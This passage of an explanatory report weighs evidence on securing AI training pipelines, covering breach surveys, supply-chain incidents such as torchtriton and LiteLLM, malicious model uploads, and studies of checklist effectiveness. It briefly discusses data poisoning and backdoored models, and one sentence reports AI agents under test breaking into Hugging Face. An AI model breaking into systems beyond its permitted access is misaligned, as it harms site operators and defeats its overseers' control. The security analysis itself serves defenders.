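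Their own tool, PickleBall, analyzes a library's code to determine what its models need to do, then blocks everything else. In a test, it blocked all 84 malicious models but opened only 79.8% of 252 harmless ones. When a protective tool stops their models from working, maintainers may respond as they did in the Flair case.

### The dependency count

Cesarano and Monperrus's April 2026 mapping of AI software measures how much outside code developers depend on, but not whether they check it. They listed the functions an AI system needs and asked a language model to suggest open-source projects for each. They kept a project only if a primary source, such as a company's engineering blog, confirmed that someone used it in production. They then pinned each of the 48 projects to a specific version and used standard package managers to list its dependencies.

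The count includes only direct dependencies for C and C++ projects, so the total of 11,508 packages is probably too low. The 48 projects also may not match the exact set of software that any one company runs. Shared infrastructure, such as monitoring and container software, accounts for 51 million of the 82.6 million lines of code in the projects themselves. This may be the most useful result for security, because a compromised package there could affect data collection, training and deployment at once.

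### Why IBM's 97% figure misleads

The best-known statistic on access controls comes from IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025). Researchers interviewed staff at 600 organisations that had suffered a data breach between March 2024 and February 2025. Of these, 13% reported a breach involving an AI model or application, and 97% of that group lacked proper AI access controls. IBM (2025) put both figures in the headline of its press release and also claimed in the release that "ungoverned systems are more likely to be breached".

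IBM's 97% figure doesn't show that the controls reduce breaches, because IBM did not publish a matching figure for organisations that had no AI breach. If almost all organisations lacked the controls, almost all those breached would lack them too, even if the controls made no difference.

An odds ratio measures how strongly lacking the controls is associated with an AI breach. Among organisations with a breach, the odds of lacking the controls were 97 to 3, or about 32. Dividing this by the odds for organisations without a breach gives the odds ratio. A ratio of 1 means no association, and a ratio of 8 means that the odds of a breach were eight times as high for organisations that lacked the controls.

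| Other organisations lacking the controls | Their odds of lacking them | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99 | 0.3 |
| 97% | 32 | 1 |
| 90% | 9 | 3.6 |
| 80% | 4 | 8 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 22 |

The published figures fit every row, including the first, in which the controls would appear to do harm.

The 97% is also based on about 78 organisations with an AI breach (13% of 600), so only two or three of them had proper controls. The odds of lacking proper controls were 38 to 1 if two had them, but 25 to 1 if three did.

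All 600 organisations in the survey had suffered some kind of breach, so the researchers could at best have compared AI breaches with other breaches. IBM warns that the sample was not scientific and that nobody should calculate margins of error from it. The results also seem sensitive to wording. IBM reports that 63% of organisations had no AI governance policies, but that 87% had no policies or processes to reduce AI risk.

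A year later, IBM published part of the missing comparison. In a new sample of 602 breached organisations, more than 20% reported a breach targeting AI (IBM, 2026). *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (IBM, 2026) reports that 92% of the organisations with an AI breach lacked proper access controls, while only 40% of all organisations reported using access controls on AI models and data.

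If both questions measured the same thing and exactly 20% of the sample had an AI breach, then about 52% of the other organisations lacked the controls, which gives an odds ratio of about 11. This is the best evidence in either survey that access controls may help, but it is weak. One question asked about "proper" controls, and an organisation might decide that its controls weren't proper because an attacker had got past them. Organisations with better controls may also have had bigger security teams, which could have prevented breaches in other ways.

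Neither survey was designed to study the training pipeline. In 2025, only about 20 organisations, 26% of those with an AI incident, traced it to a model trained in-house. IBM also reports that 30% of organisations with a breach involving an AI model had robust checks on training data, and 32% audited their models regularly. It gives no comparison figures for these percentages either.

### Malicious packages and models

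Incident reports can show whether a particular control was missing. In December 2022 an attacker uploaded a package called torchtriton to PyPI, the public index of Python software. PyTorch's nightly builds, which are daily test versions, needed a package with the same name from PyTorch's own server. The standard installer gave priority to the public copy, so people who installed a nightly build on Linux between 25 and 30 December could get the attacker's code, which collected login keys and other files and sent them out. The attack did not affect PyTorch's stable releases.

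A list of approved hashes would have blocked the attacker's package, but PyTorch's nightly installation relied on the package's name. Fixed hashes are awkward for software that changes every day, so reserving the name on PyPI would have been more practical. PyTorch's developers later reserved the name and renamed the real package.

LiteLLM is an open-source package that lets a program use models from many companies. Cesarano and Monperrus recount that in early 2026, attackers compromised a dependency in the automated system that builds and publishes the package. This let them publish a version with a backdoor that stole cloud credentials, login keys and other secrets.

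Limiting what each build tool could access and requiring a person to approve each release could have helped the LiteLLM project. At least the first control was missing or too weak, since a compromised tool gave the attackers a way to publish. Users who had pinned their version of LiteLLM would have avoided the bad release until they next updated. A signature might not have protected users, because attackers who can publish as the project may also be able to sign as it.

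Attackers can distribute malicious models without breaking into anything, because anyone can open a Hugging Face account and upload a file. Cesarano and Monperrus report that in February 2024 researchers disclosed about 100 models on the site containing code that would run on any computer that loaded them.

Controls against this attack already existed but were optional. Hugging Face had released SafeTensors in September 2022, and PyTorch had added its restricted loader that November. Kellas and colleagues note that PyTorch did not turn the loader on by default until a later version, so in February 2024 users had to know about it and choose it. Changing the default protected people who had never read a checklist, but not those whose software turns the loader off.

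In July 2026, AI agents that were being tested broke into Hugging Face, so the sites that distribute models need protection as well as the files they host.

### Illegal images in LAION-5B

In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a public dataset of five billion captioned images. Developers had used it to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. The images were already on the web when the dataset's compilers collected links to them, so no attack was needed to introduce them.

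Screening the images against records of known abuse material before release could have caught many of the abusive ones. Any screening done was not enough. Spot checks would have been almost useless because only about one image in five million was confirmed as abuse material.

The Stanford researchers recommended that developers retire models trained on LAION-5B and stop distributing them where feasible. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that nobody could list all of these models, because no software connected them to the dataset. If developers had published signed attestations naming the dataset, it would have been possible to list their models. Among these incidents, this is the strongest practical case for provenance records, which would have made the clean-up far easier even though they would not have kept the images out.

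### A conviction at Google and an allegation at OpenAI

In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. ITPro's *Former Google engineer convicted of economic espionage* reports that he took more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents between May 2022 and April 2023 and put them in a personal cloud account. The documents described the chips, networks and software that Google uses to train and run large models. Prosecutors said he was secretly working with two Chinese technology companies and setting up his own.

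Ding was an employee, so he didn't need to break in. The trade secrets in the case concerned hardware and software designs rather than model weights, and this changes which controls would have helped. A limit of 400 kilobytes an hour on outgoing data is low enough to protect a large weights file, but two thousand pages of plain text come to about 6 megabytes, which could be copied out under that limit in about 15 hours.

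Narrower access to the documents, or a block on uploads to personal accounts, would have been more relevant. He took documents for almost a year despite whatever controls Google had in place. The case shows the risk of protecting only model weights, since a competitor could learn a lot from the design of a training system.

In the other case, which is unproven, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer in October 2026 with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. Constantin (2026), in *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US*, reports that a recording device was found behind a television in an executive conference room on 30 September, and that a second was allegedly in an unattended bag five days later. OpenAI fired the engineer on the day of his arrest. No plea had been reported by 14 October, and he is presumed innocent.

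According to the complaint, he had no authority to enter the room. If so, either the lock was inadequate or nobody enforced the rule against entry. Regular searches for hidden devices are the obvious way to detect this kind of recording, but the published account doesn't show whether the first one was found in a search or by chance.

OpenAI says nobody took model weights, source code or customer data. The device's contents were encrypted when the company found it, and officials have not said what it recorded. The charge concerns speech, which most controls on a training pipeline don't cover, even though staff might discuss training methods or security weaknesses in such a room.

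### The limits of incident evidence

These cases are a poor sample of all attacks because some kinds are much easier to notice. The PyTorch and LiteLLM attackers ran code that copied secrets and sent them over a network, which security staff know how to look for. Stolen weights and dormant backdoors are much harder to notice. Suppose attackers succeed with malicious packages 100 times and steal weights 100 times, and victims notice 90 of the package attacks and 10 of the thefts. The public record would then contain nine times as many package attacks as thefts.

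Incident reports also omit prevented attacks. When an installer rejects a package because its hash is wrong, an engineer fixes the problem and probably tells nobody outside the company. Public reports therefore cover a control's failures but may include none of its successes, so its success rate can't be calculated from them alone.

Hindsight can also make a control look more effective than it would have been. Once investigators know how an attacker got in, they can nearly always name a control that would have closed that route. PyTorch's developers could have reserved one package name, but before the attack they would have had to work out which of many names mattered. A blocked attacker might also have tried another route. Ding, for example, could have photographed his screen if Google had blocked his uploads. So a finding that a control "would have prevented" an incident shows only that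 the control would have stopped that attacker from using that method.

A fairer test of a control would include organisations that had the same weakness but were never attacked, and those that had the control but were breached anyway. Incident reports rarely mention either group. Much of the information also comes from people with an interest in the outcome, such as prosecutors or the company that lost the data.

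The evidence is weakest for deliberate poisoning. None of these incidents is a confirmed malicious poisoning of a major commercial model. The images in LAION-5B were harmful, but there is no sign that anyone posted them to change how a model behaves. In IBM's 2025 survey, 15% of the organisations with an AI incident, only about 12, reported data poisoning. IBM doesn't name them or explain how they identified the poisoning.

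Cesarano and Monperrus write that the AI supply chain is "under active attack at the data and model layers". The malicious models on Hugging Face support the claim about the model layer. For the data layer, Cesarano and Monperrus cite experiments in which researchers did the poisoning. Carlini and colleagues found no malicious use of their expired-domain attack, but they checked only that method.

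To confirm a real case of data poisoning, an investigator would need to find the poisoned documents in the training data, show that they changed the released model, and produce evidence that someone planted them on purpose. For most commercial models, only the developer has the training data. An outsider who finds strange behaviour can report it but usually can't tell poisoning from an ordinary flaw in the data. A developer that finds poisoned data may have commercial reasons not to disclose it.

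## Whether adopting a checklist changes outcomes

Nobody appears to have published the most direct test of a training-security checklist, which would compare AI developers that adopted one with similar developers that didn't, and count the poisonings, thefts and other breaches in each group. A company or an insurer may hold relevant data privately. The nearest research, *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025), analyses security problems that developers of AI projects discussed on GitHub and Hugging Face. It finds that fixes for problems with models and data were scarce and often indirect, but it does not compare developers by whether they followed a checklist. IBM's breach surveys can't provide that comparison either, because every organisation in them had suffered a breach.

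Surgery, general cyber security, open-source software and AI research all have data on what happened after people adopted a checklist or its controls.

### Two surgical studies with different results

The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items, such as confirming the patient's identity and the site of the operation. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested it at eight hospitals in eight countries, including the United States and Tanzania. They compared surgical patients from before and after the hospitals introduced the checklist. Deaths fell by nearly half and complications by more than a third.

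Hospitals around the world then took up the checklist. In Ontario, Canada, a policy pressed every hospital to adopt one, which let researchers see how it worked in ordinary use. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) asked the province's acute care hospitals when they had adopted a checklist, then used administrative health records to compare outcomes in the three months before and three months after adoption. According to AHRQ PSNet, a US government site on patient safety, none of the outcomes improved, including length of stay and readmissions.

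| | Eight-hospital study | Ontario study |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8, in eight countries | 101, in one province |
| Sample before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 patients | 109,341 and 106,360 procedures |
| Deaths | 1.5% before, 0.8% after | 0.71% before, no significant change after |
| Complications | 11.0% before, 7.0% after | 3.86% before, 3.82% after |

The Ontario study was easily large enough to detect an effect like the earlier one. A 36% fall would have cut the complication rate to about 2.5%, which means roughly 1,500 fewer cases in three months.

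The eight-hospital study may have overstated the benefit. It had no comparison group, so anything else that improved at those hospitals during the year would look like an effect of the checklist. Staff who know that researchers are watching may also take more care. The Ontario study also compared outcomes before and after adoption, but it used routine records, so the researchers' attention was less likely to affect the results.

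The hospitals also introduced the checklist in different ways. Haynes and colleagues tested a programme for introducing it, which involves more than handing out a form. The commentary in Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World* notes that outcomes improved even though staff did not complete every item, and describes a debate over whether the list itself or an accompanying change in culture made the difference. A policy can put a form in every operating theatre without changing how surgeons and nurses talk to each other.

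Some Ontario staff may have ticked the boxes without doing the checks. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* reports this view from Dr Leape, who wrote an editorial on the study and worked at the same Harvard school as Haynes. But false reporting can explain only part of the gap. If the checklist cuts complications by 36% when a team uses it properly and does nothing otherwise, teams would have to have used it properly in only about 3% of operations to produce Ontario's relative fall of about 1%. Chance could have hidden a somewhat larger effect, but it is hard to believe real use was near that low.

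Ontario's patients had fewer recorded complications to begin with, which left less room for improvement. However, Psych Safety, which summarises research on workplace safety, notes that Haynes and colleagues still found the earlier benefit when they analysed richer and poorer sites separately. The most likely explanation for the different results is that the first study overestimated the benefit and hospitals in the second made weak use of the checklist.

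Later research has not settled whether adopting a checklist changes outcomes. *Surgical checklists* calls evaluations of the WHO list overwhelmingly positive and cites a study of emergency surgery in which deaths fell by 62%, but adds that the list's use in practice sometimes fell short. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a 2016 review of 25 studies, found mixed results. One US study in that review covered 6,935 patients and combined the checklist with team training, monitoring and coaching. Infections after colorectal surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%, but the overall infection rate barely changed and deaths did not fall. The review lists nine outcomes for this study. Even if a checklist had no effect on any of nine independent outcomes, there would be a 37% chance of at least one statistically significant result.

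Another review, *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* (2024), covers 13 studies, none of them randomised. Five compared results before and after a hospital introduced the checklist, so they share the main weakness of the eight-hospital study.

### Insurance claims under Cyber Essentials

The UK's Cyber Essentials scheme is closer to model security because it deals with attackers. It certifies organisations that have five basic controls in place, including firewalls, prompt software updates and limits on user access. In *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a 2024 UK government speech, a minister said that certified organisations were 92% less likely to make an insurance claim, and offered this as proof that the scheme works.

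An earlier version of the figure was 80%. CyberSmart's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024) explains that the figure compares organisations that have the same insurance policy, with and without the certificate. This is fairer than comparing insured with uninsured firms, but it does not rule out the main rival explanation, that careful firms choose to get certified. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that just over 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organisations held a certificate in February 2024. These few probably paid more attention to security than the rest before applying.

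Nobody knows how much of the 92% difference in claims comes from this selection. To explain all of it, selection would have to account for the gap between 100 claims from uncertified organisations and 8 from the same number of certified ones.

| Claims that certified firms would have made without the scheme | Claims they made | Reduction due to the controls |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (no selection) | 8 | 92% |
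| 50 | 8 | 84% |
| 25 | 8 | 68% |
| 10 | 8 | 20% |
| 8 (all selection) | 8 | 0% |

The controls could have no effect only if the certified firms were more than twelve times safer than the others for unrelated reasons. That seems unlikely, so the controls probably prevent some claims, though perhaps far fewer than the headline suggests.

There are two other reasons to be cautious about the 92% figure. CyberSmart notes that many certification providers include the insurance free, so firms that got their policy this way may forget to claim on it, and firms that sought out the same policy may have expected trouble. The figure also rose from 80% to 92% in about a year, which means that relative claims fell from 20 per 100 to 8. A small number of claims could produce that change. The UK government repeated the 92% figure when it reported that certifiers issued 38,591 basic certificates in the year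 to June 2025.

Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) is an independent study of the scheme. The UK government says on its page for the evaluation, *Cyber Essentials scheme*, that the research found the scheme protects organisations of all sizes, including larger ones that also use other standards. For insurance, the evaluation cites the 80% figure from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), so it does not provide a second measurement of claims.

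Selection bias is less of a problem when a customer requires certification. NCSC's *Cyber Essentials FAQs* describe a wealth management company that asked more than 2,800 independent businesses in its network to get Cyber Essentials Plus, a version of the certificate that includes technical testing. Security incidents fell by about 80%. But the example has no comparison group of similar businesses that were free to ignore the scheme. If the company acted after an unusually bad year, incidents would probably have fallen anyway.

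### When better security finds more faults

Researchers can measure security practices in open-source software directly, because the code and its history are public. The OpenSSF Scorecard tool checks GitHub projects for practices such as code review and gives each project a score out of 10.

Zahan, Shohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?*, compared the security-practice scores of 2,422 JavaScript and Python packages with the number of vulnerabilities that public databases listed for each. Each extra point was associated with about half a vulnerability more, although the researchers had expected packages with safer practices to have fewer.

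This does not mean that the practices did harm. The packages averaged 72 million downloads, and popular software attracts more people looking for flaws. A project that reviews its code carefully may also find and report more of its own. The score reflected only the previous 90 days, while the vulnerabilities could be years old, so some projects may have tightened their practices because of past faults. The sample also included only packages with at least one reported vulnerability, so it left out any package whose good practices had kept its record clean.

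In *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption*, Zahan and Williams (2025) corrected several of these problems using a sample of 146,951 JavaScript packages. They counted only vulnerabilities that were open at the time, including those in a package's dependencies. They matched high-scoring packages with low-scoring ones that were similar in size, age, popularity, and number of contributors and dependencies. The high-scoring packages had about 1.9 fewer open vulnerabilities. The average across the whole sample was 16.4, although at least half the packages had no more than one.

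Part of this result may be circular, because the overall score is a weighted average that includes a check for unfixed vulnerabilities. Unless the researchers removed that check, a package with many vulnerabilities would automatically score lower. Their results for individual practices avoid this problem. Pinning dependencies to specific versions and restricting changes to the main branch were both associated with fewer vulnerabilities. Code review was associated with more, probably because reviewers find faults that would otherwise stay hidden.

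After matching, the high-scoring packages took about 75 days longer to replace vulnerable dependencies, compared with an average of nearly 1,100 days. Small, old projects were slower, perhaps because the extra practices gave a small team more work, while larger and newer projects with many contributors were faster. Zahan and Williams warn that their data come from a single point in time and that well-run projects may differ in ways they could not measure.

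The same detection problem could mislead anyone comparing AI developers. Suppose thieves steal weights from 2% of developers without a checklist each year, and one victim in ten notices. Suppose also that the checklist halves the theft rate to 1% but improves logging enough that half the victims notice. Developers without the checklist would then report thefts at a rate of 0.2% a year and those with it at 0.5%, so the checklist would appear to have more than doubled thefts when it had halved them.

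*The "4W+1H" of Software Supply Chain Security Checklist for Critical Infrastructure* (2025) describes a study in which researchers matched the methods used in three major software incidents to the controls in ten security frameworks. They concluded that an organisation that complied fully with every major framework would still be vulnerable to some supply-chain attacks.

### How AI researchers fill in checklists

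AI researchers already fill in checklists when they submit papers to major conferences. The checklists ask whether the paper reports details such as the computing equipment used, and authors answer yes, no or not applicable. They concern good research rather than security, but they show how people in the field respond to checklists.

Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed 10,405 submissions to four conferences on language technology in 2020 and 2021. They compared the accepted papers with 50 papers from 2018, before the checklist existed, that other researchers had checked by hand. Authors reported eight of ten items more often once the checklist was in use, but the rates then hardly changed from one conference to the next. The comparison probably overstates the checklist's effect, because the later figures come from the authors' own answers.

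Papers with more "yes" answers were more likely to be accepted, but those with all "yes" answers were accepted less often than this trend predicted. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some of these authors answered "yes" throughout without checking. They also report that 38.8% of 2019 submissions to NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, claimed to provide code. Reviewers confirmed this for only 27.7% of submissions, so more than a quarter of the claims failed the check.

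Magnusson and colleagues recommended publishing the completed forms to make authors more accountable. The EMNLP conference did this in 2025, and *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) analysed the forms for 3,214 accepted papers. In the main conference, 44.9% of the "no" answers that needed an explanation had either no explanation or one of at most ten words. Over half of the authors did not discuss any risks of their work.

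Some forms contained contradictory answers, such as that the authors had used no datasets or other research materials and that they had documented them. The paper's abstract puts this at 6% of checklists, but its detailed count for the main part of the conference is 281 of 1,809, or 15.5%. Other authors referred readers to a section that did not answer the question.

Word counts are a crude test of honesty, since a short answer such as "not applicable to our work" may be true. About one in six authors said that they had not discussed risks and then left the explanation blank, which is harder to excuse. Authors gave the fewest poor explanations for questions about experiments. They can take those details from their own records, whereas a question about risks requires them to think about something new. They could answer the vaguer security items, such as using reliable data sources, just as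 poorly as the questions about risks.

Publishing the forms did not prevent careless answers, though it may have reduced them. To address some of the faults more directly, Jinnath and Zhao propose that the form block contradictory answers and reject empty explanations.

### Which conditions carry over to model training

Checklists seem to work better when the people who will use them help to introduce them. An expert quoted in *Study: Safety checklist reduces mortality* advises hospitals to put clinicians in charge, win support at every level, try the list in one operating theatre first and give staff feedback. An AI developer could similarly have one research team try two-person approval for exports of model weights, then measure the delays and fix the worst of them before extending the rule to other teams. This approach carries over well from hospitals because it depends on the developer's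 managers and staff rather than on the attacker.

Someone also has to check that people do what they report, as the Ontario hospitals and the NeurIPS code claims both show. This is easier in model training than in surgery, because software can block an unsigned checkpoint from loading but can't make a surgeon listen to a nurse. Model training loses this advantage when a decision needs judgement, such as whether to trust a data supplier.

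The team behind the eight-hospital study said that checklists must be "short, extremely simple, and carefully tested in the real world", according to Harvard School of Public Health's *Hospital sites demonstrate surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications*. The published guidance on secure training is much longer than the surgical list, and nobody appears to have tested it in this way. But developers need to set up many of the controls only once. The list that an engineer works through before each training run could be quite short:

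- the dataset's hashes match the approved manifest;
- a second person has approved this version of the code;
- connections to outside networks fail;
- no temporary access permission has outlived its purpose.

Unlike surgical hazards, attackers can adapt to a checklist by reading the published security guidance and looking for whatever it leaves out. The Cyber Essentials scheme suggests that basic controls can still help, but it targets common attacks, where the attacker can move on to an easier victim. The same should be true of most malicious packages and of opportunistic theft of weights, but a state agency that wants one particular company's model has no such alternative. An attacker who poisons web pages can make up for a filter by posting more pages.

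If attackers do move on to uncertified firms, certified firms would make fewer insurance claims even if the total number of attacks stayed the same. A developer would still benefit from the checklist, but a government that hoped to reduce theft across the whole industry might not achieve that.

The condition that model training meets least well is frequent, visible failure. About one patient in nine had a complication at the eight hospitals before they introduced the checklist, so the researchers could see a change within a year. A standard formula gives the number of cases that a study needs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level:

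*n* ≈ 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the failure rates without and with the checklist. Detecting a fall in complications from 11% to 7% takes about 800 patients in each group. If 2% of developers suffered a theft each year and a checklist halved that rate, a study would need about 2,300 developer-years of data in each group. That would take 230 years with ten developers in each group, even if every victim noticed the theft.

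Planted tests can make failures more frequent and easier to see. Once a week, a trusted tester could try to copy a dummy checkpoint or slip a harmless marked document into a dataset. The tester would know about every attempt, including those that nobody else noticed. A developer with several training teams could introduce the checklist to them in random order and compare how often these attempts succeed before and after each team adopts it. Otherwise, the most careful teams might go first and make the checklist look better than it is. The results would cover only the methods tested, and a real attacker might choose another.
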